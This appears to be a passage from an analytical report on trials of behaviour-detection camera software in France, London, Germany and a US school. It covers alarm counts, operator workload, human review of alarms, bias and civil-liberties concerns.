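The software also did better in corridors and other enclosed spaces than in the open, which may be because of camera height. RATP's cameras are at most about 2.7 metres above the floor, while the police often put theirs high up. High cameras are safer from theft and damage, but the software works less well from that distance. The committee describes intrusion detection from a low, well-lit camera as excellent, and says abandoned-object detection from a very high camera had the most errors.

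Low cameras, however, make the platform-edge error worse. Suppose a camera 2.6 metres up and 2.85 metres from the platform edge looks straight across the platform. By the formula given earlier, the head of a passenger 1.7 metres tall will appear over the track when the passenger stands more than a metre from the camera. Real cameras usually look along the platform at an angle, which changes the numbers.

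The police concluded that the software needs its own fixed cameras, because turning or zooming a camera spoils its calibration. They could put up a temporary camera within days, compared with about a year for a permanent one, but had less choice about where to put it.

### Cannes after its film festival

Cannes had the worst start. During the 13 days of the festival in May 2024, its 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms, an average of one every 30 seconds around the clock. One municipal police officer per shift was assigned to monitor them. The officers dealt with 25,639 alarms, none of which needed an officer on the ground, and never got to the other 11,555. Only the rules for entering a zone and for moving the wrong way worked, and the people found inside forbidden zones were all security guards from the festival building.

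The town tried again at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and a Christmas market. It chose lower cameras with a resolution that suited the software, raised the threshold for alarms, and worked more closely with Videtics, which put a technician on call. A national police officer who knew the town joined the preparations. An on-screen log replaced the register that staff had filled in by hand.

Officers and their managers found the later system far more usable but said many alarms were still wrong. The software now spotted the rifles of soldiers on patrol, which it had missed in May. Only one alarm in the whole series sent officers to a scene, after the weapon detector flagged a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

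It is hard to tell how much of this came from recalibration, because the committee's summary gives no alarm counts for the later occasions and other things changed too. The crowds were different, the hours were shorter, and a higher threshold cuts alarms even if the software has not improved. The Christmas market ran long enough for technicians to refine the settings, but the marathon did not. During the race, the direction in the wrong-way rule was reversed, and the supplier found the fix too late to use it. At the awards ceremony, nobody had told the technicians enough about the organisers' barriers and tents, so some zones were in the wrong places.

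### The committee's verdict and the operators' case

The committee called the software's operational value "limited but real". It found that very few interventions had depended on the software. The police had one, and SNCF had seven, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. RATP's checkers passed 62 cases to the security control room over the whole trial. RATP describes all 62 as operational interventions, but the committee says only some led to staff going to the scene.

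The software was most useful where there were too few staff to see everything but somebody could still arrive quickly. The best example was Vaires-sur-Marne, where police used it to watch a large area closed to the public, with bicycle patrols nearby and drones to check alarms. By contrast, the committee saw a camera pointed at a side entrance where police officers were already standing. SNCF left out the stations near the Stade de France because they had plenty of staff, and others because nobody could have reached the tracks in time to help.

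The operators argue that the Olympics were a poor test because police, soldiers, transport staff and volunteers were present in exceptional numbers. SNCF expects the same software to lead to many more interventions in a normal period. This is plausible, and the experience at Vaires-sur-Marne supports it, but the trial did not include a comparable ordinary period. Fewer staff would also mean fewer people to respond to alarms.

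They also point to the consequences of late detection. The person SNCF's operators found on the Eurostar tracks had crawled under a locomotive, and an accident there could have stopped trains between Paris and London for hours. SNCF's share of the budget comes to about €34,000 for each of its seven interventions. That looks expensive unless an intervention prevents a death or a day of cancelled trains, and it is hard to know which ones did.

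Detecting abandoned objects early is useful because it gives staff a chance to find the owner while they are still in the station. SNCF sets up a security cordon around some 14,000 objects a year, and RATP reports that the number of abandoned objects on its network rose by 263% between 2019 and 2023. However, the software in the trial was wrong about most of the objects it flagged.

RATP says that it learned of dangerous behaviour on its tracks that staff would not otherwise have known about, and sent teams to deal with it. According to the committee, RATP also halved its response time to alarms, although the report does not give the times. The Paris police would like to be able to switch the software on at short notice after an incident. For example, when fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes were damaged three nights running, they considered using a line-crossing rule, but the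 law and the paperwork ruled it out. Officers went through the footage themselves and found that a marten had caused the damage.

The committee declined to conclude from all this whether such software is worthwhile in general, because the trial covered few products and unusual occasions.

### A year at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, tried a much wider range of labels at a single station. From October 2022 to the end of September 2023, software from a project with Virgin Media O2 ran on analogue cameras about 20 years old that were already installed at Willesden Green in north-west London. The software produced over 44,000 alarms and other detections, according to TfL's *Smart Stations*, the project team's own review. About 25,000 were used only for statistics. The other 19,000 or so went to the station's supervisors, an average of 55 a day.

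| Trigger | Count | What TfL reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 | Almost all used for statistics only |
| Passing a closed-off or platform-end gate | just over 7,000 | Train drivers kept setting off one gate, which TfL removed |
| Over the yellow line for 30 seconds | 2,194 | Over 300 alarms led to an announcement |
| On a bench for 10 minutes | 1,953 | Meant to help prevent suicides |
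| Unfolded bicycle or e-scooter | 644 | Switched off because of false alarms |
| Unattended item | 76 | "Promising results" |
| Arms raised | 66 | No violence against staff reported |
| Weapon | 6 | No real weapon reported |

These counts include events that staff staged to train and test the software, so nobody can work out from them how often real events occurred. For example, a police firearms officer walked around the closed station with a handgun and a machete, which may account for some or all of the six weapon alarms.

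According to TfL's presentation of the results, staff marked only 1% of the alarms as invalid, meaning that the software had got it wrong. This isn't a reliable false alarm rate, because staff acknowledged just over 60% of the alarms and the software closed any still open after an hour. One per cent of the 19,000 alarms is 190, but the bicycle and scooter trigger alone raised 644, and TfL switched it off because so many were false. Supervisors therefore probably left many false alarms unmarked. A trial that relies on busy staff to report errors needs somebody to re-check a random sample of alarms.

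Several triggers failed even though their detections were correct. The litter detector accurately found newspapers and paper cups, but TfL turned it off because the alarms annoyed staff. The gate alarm went off each time a driver walked through after emptying a train that terminated there, which happened more often than the designers had realised. Both produced operational false alarms, as cleaning equipment did in French stations.

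Aggression is the trigger closest to what the police in Germany want to detect. TfL had too few training examples of it, so it used "arms raised" instead, a gesture staff could also make to call for help. The French Interior Ministry's survey of similar systems abroad, *Comparaison européenne et internationale sur les traitements algorithmiques en matière de vidéoprotection*, reports that passengers set off this alarm several times just by lifting an arm.

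Unlike the French operators, TfL was able to watch hours of recordings for fare dodgers the software had missed and use these examples to train it further. The number of fare evasion alarms then rose sharply, which suggests that the earlier version had missed a great many. Watching recordings also helped the team reduce false alarms. The software had been flagging children who followed a parent through the gates, so the team excluded anyone shorter than the gate. But the review gives no miss rate for fare evasion or any other behaviour, before or after the extra training.

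The equipment also failed in ways that could have been mistaken for a lack of incidents. When a graphics processor stopped working, the supervisors' screen showed no alarms for the triggers that depended on it. Another time, a SIM card's data allowance ran out, and the system was offline for several days before anyone found the cause. In September 2022 a device sent about 4 million frames in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000, which overloaded the computer that analysed them. TfL then created reports on whether each camera was online and how many frames a second it delivered. Any trial needs a record like this, because otherwise hours when the software was not running count as hours without false alarms. Direct sunlight and strong shadows across the benches also caused errors.

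In early 2025, TfL was looking for other stations to host similar trials later that year, according to *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*, a local news report.

### Mannheim, Hamburg and Berlin

The German police trials concentrate on violence, which the French decree left out. The state of Baden-Württemberg, the city of Mannheim, its police and the Fraunhofer institute IOSB started theirs in 2018, according to BDK's *Vorstellung des Projekts KI-Videoschutz beim Polizeipräsidium Mannheim* (2023). The software classifies behaviour from the positions of people's joints. A conclusive evaluation isn't due until the beginning of 2027, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Evaluation of video surveillance in Mannheim not until 2027*. The state's interior ministry has said that, based on experience so far, video surveillance can contribute to safety in places with a lot of crime. That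 statement is about cameras in general and doesn't show how many fights the software detects.

In July 2023, Hamburg became the second city to test the software, starting a three-month trial on a square called Hansaplatz. Euro Security's *Polizeiarbeit der Zukunft* lists hitting, kicking, pushing and the gathering of onlookers among the behaviours the software is meant to detect. Officers in the local police station receive the alarms and decide whether there is any danger. The survey by the Ministère de l'Intérieur describes the Mannheim and Hamburg trials but gives no error count for either. Police reportedly reached one assault in Hamburg in time, which is encouraging, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of assaults the software missed and the number of false alarms officers checked.

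Mannheim was well placed to produce such figures. According to Fraunhofer IOSB's *Intelligent video surveillance enhances safety and privacy*, the new software and the ordinary monitoring ran at the same time on separate computers during development. As long as the officers couldn't see the alarms, this gave police the two separate lists of fights that a capture-recapture estimate needs. A buyer can get two such lists by having the software record its alarms for the first few weeks without showing them to staff.

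Berlin started continuous monitoring at Kottbusser Tor without waiting for Mannheim's evaluation. The city's older test site, the railway station Südkreuz, has hosted trials of both face recognition and behaviour detection, so an error rate quoted from there could refer to either.

Belgian police reported that cameras used to detect fly-tipping in two districts of Antwerp led to 87 fines in three weeks. The software took 3.5 hours to go through footage that would have taken an officer 70, according to press coverage cited in an annex to the Comité d'évaluation's report. These figures don't show how much dumping the software missed or how often it flagged someone who had dumped nothing. The annex also cites a human rights group's account of police in Brussels who could not respond to every alarm, partly because so many were false.

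### Counting alarms in a shop

When a shop tests shoplifting detection, the gap between correct and relevant alarms is especially wide, because many customers who put an item into their own bag go on to pay for it.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop in a day. Five hide an item and steal it, and another 50 put items in their own bag and pay at the till. If the software catches 80% of each group, it raises 44 alarms, 4 of them for thieves. The supplier can truthfully report that every alarm was correct, because each shows an item going into a bag, but only 9% are relevant to the shop.

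Shops can check alarms in a way that railways can't, because their tills record what people pay for. Staff can keep each alarm open until the customer has paid or left, then record the result. This gives a real measure of precision, provided staff follow up every alarm and not just those about customers they already found suspicious. Otherwise, their suspicions determine which thefts are counted.

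Missed thefts are harder to count, but stock records help. Staff can count a few easily stolen products every evening, then take the number missing and subtract the number sold and the number taken in thefts that the software caught. The remainder is a rough upper limit on the missed thefts of those products, because goods also disappear through damage, delivery errors and theft by employees.

A fall in losses after installation is weak evidence that the software works. Shops usually buy such systems after a bad period, and losses often drop back after a bad period anyway. New signs and cameras may also deter thieves whether or not the software works. A shop can separate these effects by leaving the signs and cameras in place and passing alarms to staff only in some weeks, chosen at random. If losses are the same in weeks with and without alarms, the alarms are not reducing losses beyond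 any effect of the signs and cameras.

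## Having people check the alarms

Having a person check the alarms makes up for the software's errors only if that person makes few mistakes, and people, like software, dismiss real events and confirm false alarms. The usual reply to figures like these is that the software only makes suggestions and a person decides. The Comité d'évaluation describes the French software this way, as an aid to decisions that never replaces human judgement.

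The precision formula therefore applies a second time, to the checker's decisions, and a human check works better when more of the software's alarms are correct. Suppose a checker confirms 95% of correct alarms and rejects 95% of false ones. If 1% of the software's alarms are correct, then out of 10,000 alarms the checker confirms 95 of the 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so 84% of patrols respond to false alarms. If 79% are correct, as for RATP's intrusion alarms during the Olympics, the figure falls to 1.4%.

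### Time for each alarm

During the Cannes film festival, an officer working without a break would have had only 44 seconds for each alarm that the town did process. During the Olympics, RATP's checkers received an alarm about every 14 minutes.

Operators fall behind well before alarms take up all their time. If alarms arrive at random and each takes one minute to check, a new alarm waits on average ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ)) minutes before the operator opens it, where ρ is the share of the operator's time spent checking alarms. At 30 alarms an hour the average wait is 30 seconds, at 48 it is two minutes, and at 57 it is nine and a half minutes. Above 60 the queue keeps growing. Waits are longer when alarms come in bursts.

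People probably check alarms less well when they are rushed. In a Nottingham Trent University psychology study reported by SEN.news, trained camera operators took slightly longer than untrained observers to decide whether a scene was suspicious. The researchers think operators may wait for more information to avoid false alarms.

The Paris police concluded that checking alarms takes a full-time operator, and had trouble sparing one during busy events. A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or nearly five people on a 35-hour week before holidays and sick leave. In towns, the French decree let only municipal police officers use the software, so the civilian staff who normally watch the cameras in Cannes could not take part. The town would rather have had its officers on the street.

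The software itself created some of the work. Paris officers had to use three interfaces. The law also required a record of every alarm, but the software could not produce one, so the operator kept a spreadsheet. Officers also wanted each alarm to make a sound so they would not have to keep watching the alarm screen.

### Attention and trust

Besides checking alarms, operators have to watch screens for long periods to notice events that the software misses. Donald (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, tested 31 novices and 42 working camera operators on this task. They detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms.

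The working operators as a group showed no loss of attention over time. When Donald divided them by the kind of surveillance they did at work, the generalists got worse, and so did the novices. The specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. A single figure for how quickly operators' attention declines would therefore be misleading, and a buyer who relies on staff to catch what the software misses needs to know which kind of staff they are. The 50% comes from people searching video for behaviour, so it does not measure how well people judge footage from a camera that software has already flagged.

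Alarm checkers have a different problem, because dismissing an alarm is nearly always the right decision. Only 14 of RATP's 2,085 Olympic alarms were relevant, so a checker who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right 99.3% of the time. Assuming three shifts a day, a relevant alarm came about once every four shifts.

Some officers in Paris and Cannes were discouraged during the early tests, when they received too many alarms, most of them irrelevant. One Paris officer told the committee during the Olympics that the software was "perhaps the future, not the present". Opinions of the software rose as its settings improved. Cannes also gave its officers several screens so they could do other work between alarms.

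False alarms do not always put people off, however. One SNCF operator said they did not bother him because he could always see why they had happened, and five of SNCF's six video operators wanted the trials to continue. They were less enthusiastic about the detection of abandoned objects, where most alarms were false. This suggests that staff tolerate errors they understand, up to a point, though six people are a small sample.

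The French evidence on trust consists of opinions, and an operator can like a system and still check its alarms carelessly. The alarm log can show how long operators spend on each alarm. If the median time falls from 40 seconds to five over a few months, with the same software and cameras, operators may have stopped looking properly. They may also have become faster at recognising familiar errors, so the times should be read alongside a second measure, such as the share of staged events that operators confirm.

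Staged events also serve as training. In advice on reviewing camera footage, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) recommend practice in which people can miss targets and find out when they do. An operator who wrongly dismisses a real alarm usually doesn't find out. One staged event per shift would give checkers regular practice at recognising real events, provided they don't know when it is coming and someone can call off the patrol.

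### Showing what set off the alarm

During calibration in the French trial, technicians could see what had triggered an alarm, but operators could not in live use. SNCF's staff did not always find the cause easily, and an operator who can't find it has to guess whether the software was wrong or the danger has moved out of view.

RATP wanted a marker on the picture showing what triggered the alarm. SNCF did not, because a marker could influence its staff, and the municipal police in Cannes also stressed that human control depends on officers actively looking for themselves. A box around a suitcase saves time, and a box around a puddle may explain a false alarm. But a box also directs the operator's attention, and may draw it away from a person on the track at the other side of the picture.

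Nobody in the trial could compare operators' judgements with and without the box, but a buyer could do so in an afternoon with 200 recorded alarms, half of them correct. Each operator would judge 100 with the box and the other 100 without it, with the sets swapped between operators. If operators confirm more false alarms when they see the box, SNCF's worry is justified. A few of the recordings should show the box marking something harmless while a real event happens elsewhere, because the other recordings would not reveal misses of that kind.

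Letting operators give a first answer before the box appears may also help. This keeps their judgement independent but adds a few seconds per alarm, and the delay matters more for a person on the tracks than for a suitcase. A displayed score needs even more caution because operators can easily mistake it for a probability.

### Authority to dismiss, and someone to send

Operators need to be able to stop a camera from raising repeated false alarms, as well as judge each alarm. SNCF operators could dismiss individual alarms, but if a camera kept raising false ones, they could not switch off its detection or redraw its detection zone unless a representative of the Interior Ministry was present. The rule protected the public from unsupervised changes to the system, but it also meant operators had to keep checking alarms they already knew were false.

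A confirmed alarm is useful only if somebody can reach the place in time. SNCF left out the stations where nobody could. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second crosses 15 metres of track in 11 seconds, less time than many checks take. Alarms are more useful for trespassers who stay on the tracks, like the man at the Gare du Nord. The committee notes that alarms in unstaffed places could still show where to send patrols later, but this would not be the real-time detection that the French law allowed.

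Staff have more time to check an alarm for abandoned luggage than one for a track intrusion. SNCF has 20 minutes after finding an object to look into the circumstances, for instance by tracing the owner. A control room could therefore check track intrusions first.

### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The school's cameras ran gun-detection software from Omnilert. People had checked its alarm and correctly dismissed it before the police set out.

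Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the alarm first and passed it on, according to Matthews's *Newsweek* article *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alarm went out at 7:04 pm, and by 7:06 pm the school district's director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a county police representative had reviewed and cancelled it.

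Under the district's rules, the response should have ended there. But the software also sends alarms to other staff for information, and the school's principal opened the original text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the picture. At 7:17 pm the principal reported the alarm to the police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so that officer called the local police station. The first officer arrived at 7:23 pm, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

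Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alarm, ten of them in the police department. Someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could miss the text message cancelling the alarm. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person, but it had no attendance records to prove this. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alarms, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

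The police received a report of an armed person, passed on by a principal and a colleague, rather than a doubtful picture and notice that the alarm had been cancelled. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage of several officers looking at the picture after the search and thinking it looked more like a bag than a gun. They already knew by then that it was a bag, so this is weak evidence of what they would have decided beforehand, but nobody gave them the chance to check the picture before the search.

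The superintendent said that the system had worked as intended because it relies on people to verify alarms. The review that ended at 7:06 pm did work as intended, but the district's procedures allowed a cancelled alarm to reach the police as a live threat. The district has since retrained its administrators. A buyer could also require that a cancellation replace the picture on every phone that received it, and that police be told whether a reviewer has confirmed the alarm.

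According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's human monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that its software flagged. Of the alarms that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, that is about 400 alarms to the schools and fewer than four calls to the police. Some of the remaining alarms were for replica guns or other objects that were worth checking, so these figures aren't strict false alarm rates.

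Four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026, alleging that officials used the software with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). In a separate lawsuit, a student injured in a 2025 school shooting in Nashville alleges that Omnilert's software failed to detect the attacker's handgun. No court has established either set of allegations. If the Nashville claim is right, human checking could not have helped, because reviewers see only what the software flags.

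Omnilert's software detects objects and does not label conduct, but the distinction is not clear-cut. The inspector general found that the position and angle of the student's hand, not just the crisp packet, had triggered the alarm. The same failure to pass on a cancellation could happen with any label, including "fight" or "intrusion".

An enlarged still picture can show that an object is not a gun, but it often can't show whether two people are fighting or hugging, so reviewers of behaviour alarms need the clip and a view of the live camera. The behaviour may also end before police arrive. Police reached Kenwood 19 minutes after the alarm, when a student with a real gun might still have been carrying it. A fight would probably have been over by then, and officers would have had to work out which of the people still there had taken part.

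## Working out who is harmed, by wrong labels and by correct ones

Counting wrong labels is only part of working out who an activity recognition system harms. False alarms can bring the police to people who have done nothing, and some groups may set them off more often than others. Even a system that makes no errors can direct police attention to lawful conduct, or make people avoid the place where it runs. Officers who arrive after a correctly labelled fight may also question bystanders who took no part in it.

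### Stops and accusations after a false alarm

A false alarm harms the person on camera only if somebody acts on it. If an operator sees that the "abandoned suitcase" is a puddle and closes the alarm, the operator loses a minute. The harm is greatest when officers set out expecting a weapon or violence, as they did at Kenwood High School.

Documented cases of harm are scarce, and the clearest involve software that detects objects. It flagged a crisp packet at Kenwood and a blunt katana from a fairground stall in Cannes. An annex to the report of the Comité d'évaluation describes a 2024 trial in the New York subway of weapon scanners, which used sensors and did not label conduct. It says that "false negatives", estimated at 85%, slowed passengers down and reinforced discriminatory random checks. The annex probably means false alarms, since missed weapons would not slow anybody down.

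One reason for the scarcity is that the software has led to few interventions. The French operators' total for 2024 is only about 70, even if every case that RATP's checkers passed on counts as an intervention.

Another reason is that people rarely find out that software has flagged them. Anyone who asked a French operator for their footage had to supply details such as the time, the place and their clothing, and an employee then searched the recordings by hand. SNCF received 11 requests and could fulfil three. RATP received three, all from people the software had never flagged, and Cannes received none. During the Olympics, SNCF received no requests, and 32 people viewed its web page about the trial. The notices were often so small that even people who knew about the trial walked past them, as committee members found. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody was harmed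 by a false alarm.

France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH, expected operators to act on too many alarms. Its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024) argues that people tend to follow a computer's alerts, and that operators have a further reason to send a team if the system records every alert. During the Olympics, RATP's checkers instead dismissed nearly every alarm, but they worked in stations full of staff and could assume that a colleague would notice anything serious. An operator responsible for an empty station at night might send someone more readily.

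How staff respond to an alarm can matter more than how often the software is wrong. In the invented shop described earlier, the software flags 4 thieves a day and 40 customers who put goods in their own bag and later pay. Staff would accuse all 40 of those customers if they confronted people as soon as an alarm arrived, but none if they waited until people had passed the tills. Confronting people immediately would also mean accusing some customers repeatedly. A customer who always uses her own bag and shops once a week would be accused about 42 times a year, and she may use the bag because she is in a wheelchair and carries her shopping on her lap.

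### Who sets off more errors

In the French trial, the software sometimes flagged people, notably homeless people, as abandoned objects when they were sitting or standing still. The committee considered this more serious than flagging a bench, but does not say how often it happened. In SNCF's figures for the Olympics, furniture and lighting effects caused all but 39 of the false abandoned-object alarms, so people caused at most 39. Even a few such alarms would matter if the same people caused them repeatedly, because someone who sleeps in a station can set off the alarm every day.

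The software also failed to find some luggage owners who were sitting down. Wheelchair users are seated too, so a buyer has good reason to test whether the software finds them, especially in an intrusion zone, where nobody would notice the miss.

A correction for one group can cause errors for another. TfL excluded anyone shorter than the ticket gate from fare evasion detection, which was sensible. The same filter on a track alarm would make it miss small children, who are among those most in need of help.

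The French operators broke their counts down by event and occasion, so the figures can't show whether the software made more errors with dark skin, old age or disability. CNCDH notes that studies of face recognition have found more errors for people of African descent, particularly women. Those results don't apply directly to software that labels conduct, because it doesn't have to tell one face from another. Among the systems described so far, the closest evidence of such a difference is that two of three vision-language models recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents.

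CNCDH describes a different way that software for labelling conduct can become biased. If many of the training videos of crimes show people in hoods, the network may learn to treat a hood as a sign of risk. The training method of Sultani and colleagues would allow this. Networks that use only joint positions don't have the hood in their input, but they depend on a pose estimator that works from the full image, and loose clothing could make it misplace a joint.

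The committee found no discriminatory use of the software in the trial, but its evidence is mostly about where the cameras were. Operators had chosen stations for their closeness to an event or their number of connecting lines, and the committee saw no link between those choices and who lived nearby. This reasonably answers the charge of targeting a population, but it does not show whether the software works equally well for everyone the cameras film.

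CNCDH thinks it is almost impossible to identify the biases a network has learned, and calls the trial's legal safeguard on this point impracticable. But it says users can find discrimination in the results. A buyer can test for it with actors. For example, an actor could walk the same route 100 times with a hood and 100 times without, in pairs a minute apart. Pairs in which the software flags both walks or neither show no difference. If it flags only the hooded walk in nine pairs and only the other walk in one, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time if the hood made no difference.

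Comparing miss rates between groups takes more work. If the software misses 10% of people who walk into a zone and 20% of those who enter in a wheelchair, the buyer needs about 200 staged entries of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 of each, the expected result is three misses and six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When the rule is accurate and falls on the same few people

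Some software flags people who stay too long in one place, lie on the ground or gather outside a building. La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithmic Video Surveillance* argues that these labels fall on beggars, homeless people, sex workers and young people from working-class districts, because these people spend more of their lives in the street. According to the booklet, software from the French company Evitech flags frequent stops, groups, and people who move too slowly or too quickly, and a contract in the town of Vannes covers walking, running, sitting, bending down and crouching.

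Suppose a loitering detector raises an alarm for every five minutes that someone stays in a square. Each day, 2,000 people cross the square in a minute or so, 40 wait ten minutes for a friend, and five spend eight hours there begging or selling things. The 40 people who wait set off 80 alarms, and the five who beg or sell set off 480. Those five are about one in 400 of the people in the square, but they cause 86% of the alarms, and every alarm is correct. Limiting the software to one alarm per visit reduces their share to 5 of 45 alarms, or 11%, which is still about 45 times their share of the people in the square. Better tracking would not help them, because it would time their stays more reliably.

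The law that set up the French trial did not lead to a loitering rule. The Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsman, told the committee that the short list of permitted events helped to prevent discrimination, but some of those events also cover lawful conduct. CNCDH objects to the wrong-way rule because walking against the crowd is not an offence and an alarm about it could lead to an unjustified stop. It also asks how dense a crowd has to be before operators treat it as a problem.

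Even when a rule is neutral, the people it affects depend on where operators apply it. The committee's example is a stadium where operators monitor only the stand with younger or poorer spectators. The Défenseure des droits warns that someone could use such software to find groups standing around in poor neighbourhoods.

How police use the alarms depends on existing practice. CNCDH's *Les libertés à l'épreuve des grands événements* (2025) reports that, before the Games, charities accused the authorities of clearing people living on the street from areas near the venues. Witnesses also told the commission of appearance-based identity checks and harassment of young people nearby. CNCDH does not blame the software for this and says the removals continued a policy several years old. But accurate loitering alarms would make such a policy easier to carry out.

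### Whether people change what they do

In an open letter published by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2023), civil society groups argue that the mere presence of untargeted algorithmic surveillance can deter people from meeting, forming associations and speaking freely. CNCDH explains why even software that does not identify people might have this effect. People hear in the news about "augmented" cameras and about face recognition in authoritarian states, and the notices do not tell them in detail what the cameras detect, so they may feel more closely watched than they are. If so, software that detects only fires could deter as many people as software that recognises faces.

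The committee could not show that the trial had deterred anyone from going anywhere, or that it had encouraged anyone to go out by making them feel safer. Its main evidence is an online survey in which the polling company Verian questioned a representative sample of 1,005 people in early December 2024. In the survey, 81% supported using AI cameras to spot risky situations without recognising anybody, and a large majority said they would feel at ease and free around them. But 62% thought such cameras would make general surveillance commonplace, and 54% thought they could lead to discrimination.

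Support for cameras that recognise particular people was nearly as high, at 76%. Many respondents therefore seem to care little about the distinction between labelling behaviour and identifying individuals, which the operators use for much of their defence.

The survey measures what people say they would feel, which may differ from what they do. It also provides little information about the people most likely to stay away. A group that makes up 1% of the population would supply about ten respondents, and an online survey will reach few people who sleep in stations.

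The trial was a poor test of whether the software affects people's behaviour. Most passers-by missed the notices, and people who don't know about the software won't change their plans because of it. The events were mainly matches, concerts and festivals, which carry little risk for those who attend. Protests would be a harder test, and some Paris police officers told the committee that the software might be useful there, for example when a march suddenly changes direction.

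Researchers could test this directly by putting up large notices in a square on randomly chosen days and counting the people who sit down, meet or hand out leaflets. If the daily count typically varies by 20%, they would need about 63 days with notices and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall. They would also need to interview protest organisers separately, because a protest that never takes place can't be counted.

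### How the uses have spread

French staff suggested many other uses for the software. An RATP employee wanted it to find street vendors, and RATP mentioned locating the areas where pickpockets work, though it seems not to have used the software for this. RATP also asked for fight detection, permanent authorisation in some places, and a way to follow individuals without biometric analysis. SNCF's video operators suggested detecting vandalism and searching automatically for particular people in real time. Cannes hoped to use weapon detection in areas affected by drug dealing.

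Some of these requests, such as fight detection, would make the system better at protecting people. Others would change its purpose. Selling sunglasses without a permit endangers nobody, and searching for a particular person is no longer activity recognition.

A camera can also serve a new purpose without any change to the software. For example, an intrusion alarm in a metro depot may lead staff to someone spraying graffiti. The committee accepts this as long as the operator installed the software to protect people and not to catch graffiti writers, but an outsider would find it hard to tell which the operator intended.

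So far the law has extended the trial mainly in time and place. The trial was due to end in March 2025, but Parliament prolonged it to 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Games, and in 2026 prolonged it again to 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net. Police may now use the software around buildings and public places especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, as well as at particular events. They can do this for up to three months at a time, renewable while the threat lasts. A ministerial order will list the places, and the group fears the list could cover any town in France. It calls this a strategy of small steps, in which each extension looks too minor to cause a public debate.

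Trials have become permanent before. CNCDH cites the 2017 law that created individual surveillance orders, which restrict the movements of people whom the authorities link to terrorism. Parliament presented the law as an experiment and made it permanent in 2021. In *Algorithmic Olympics*, Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen (2025) draw on research into earlier Games to argue that host cities often serve as testing grounds for surveillance that stays afterwards or moves to other parts of society. Their article is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

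In 2026 a member of parliament proposed an amendment to create a legal basis for software that analyses customers' movements in supermarkets, but the joint committee of the two chambers removed it. La Quadrature du Net says that shops are still installing such software on a large scale.

### The operators' defence and the critics' reply

RATP argues that passengers have as much privacy as under ordinary cameras, because the software uses no biometric data. SNCF sees no particular effect on people's freedom to come and go, and says that better-managed crowds make travel easier. Both deny that the software discriminates. An intrusion rule flags anyone who enters a prohibited zone, and RATP points out that its own staff in the tunnels are the first to set it off.

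This argument is serious because leaving the choice to operators is not neutral either. An operator with 1,400 cameras has to choose whom to watch, and may choose by clothes or skin colour. A rule that flags people on a track bed directs the operator to somebody in danger, whatever that person looks like. This advantage shrinks as the label becomes vaguer, and a label such as "suspicious" may bring the operator's prejudices back in.

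The committee concluded that, as it stood, the trial did not infringe public liberties in its design or its use. It also warned about discriminatory bias, uses beyond the legal purpose and the public getting used to surveillance. The conclusion covers software limited to eight kinds of event, without biometric data, on particular occasions. A permanent system or a longer list of behaviours would need a fresh examination.

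Critics reject how the committee framed the question. La Quadrature du Net told the committee that a trial of this kind takes the evaluation outside the framework of fundamental rights, and that the Games were a pretext. During the Olympics it also filed a complaint against the Paris police with the data protection regulator, *Plainte contre un traitement de vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (2024). The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights association, told the committee that the software threatens free movement and free expression and could lead to fewer staff on the ground. Left-wing members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, proposed a permanent ban everywhere.

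The Sénat, the upper house, then judged the results too limited to justify either making the software permanent or giving it up. It cited the users' unanimous support and the committee's finding on liberties as reasons to prolong the trial. LDH's *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* (2026) objects that the authorities were using the absence of convincing results to justify an extension. The Sénat had a point, because a few months of exceptional events could not settle the matter. But if the trial is extended whether its results are good or poor, it can't end in rejection. Parliament could have avoided this by deciding in advance how many useful interventions the trial needed to continue.

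### People whom nobody finds

Switching the software off, or setting a very high threshold, also harms people. Île-de-France Mobilités, which organises public transport in the Paris region, told the committee that ordinary cameras mostly serve to check an incident that someone has already reported. If someone is lying on the track at night, there may be nobody to report it.

The invented 300-camera network used earlier gives a rough idea of the trade-off. With one alarm per run, the lower threshold catches two more events a day than the higher one and raises about 39 more false alarms. If checkers confirm 95% of the correct alarms and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, the lower threshold leads to 1.9 more responses to real events and 1.9 more responses to false alarms each day, or about 700 more of each a year.

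For trespassers on a railway, at Sydney's rate of four deaths in 2,370 incidents, reaching 700 more of them might prevent about one death a year, provided that help always arrives in time. Most people would accept 700 patrols to an empty track in return. If the label is "fight", the same 700 errors send officers who expect violence to groups of friends. A buyer should therefore set the threshold separately for each label, according to what happens to the people on camera when the software is wrong.

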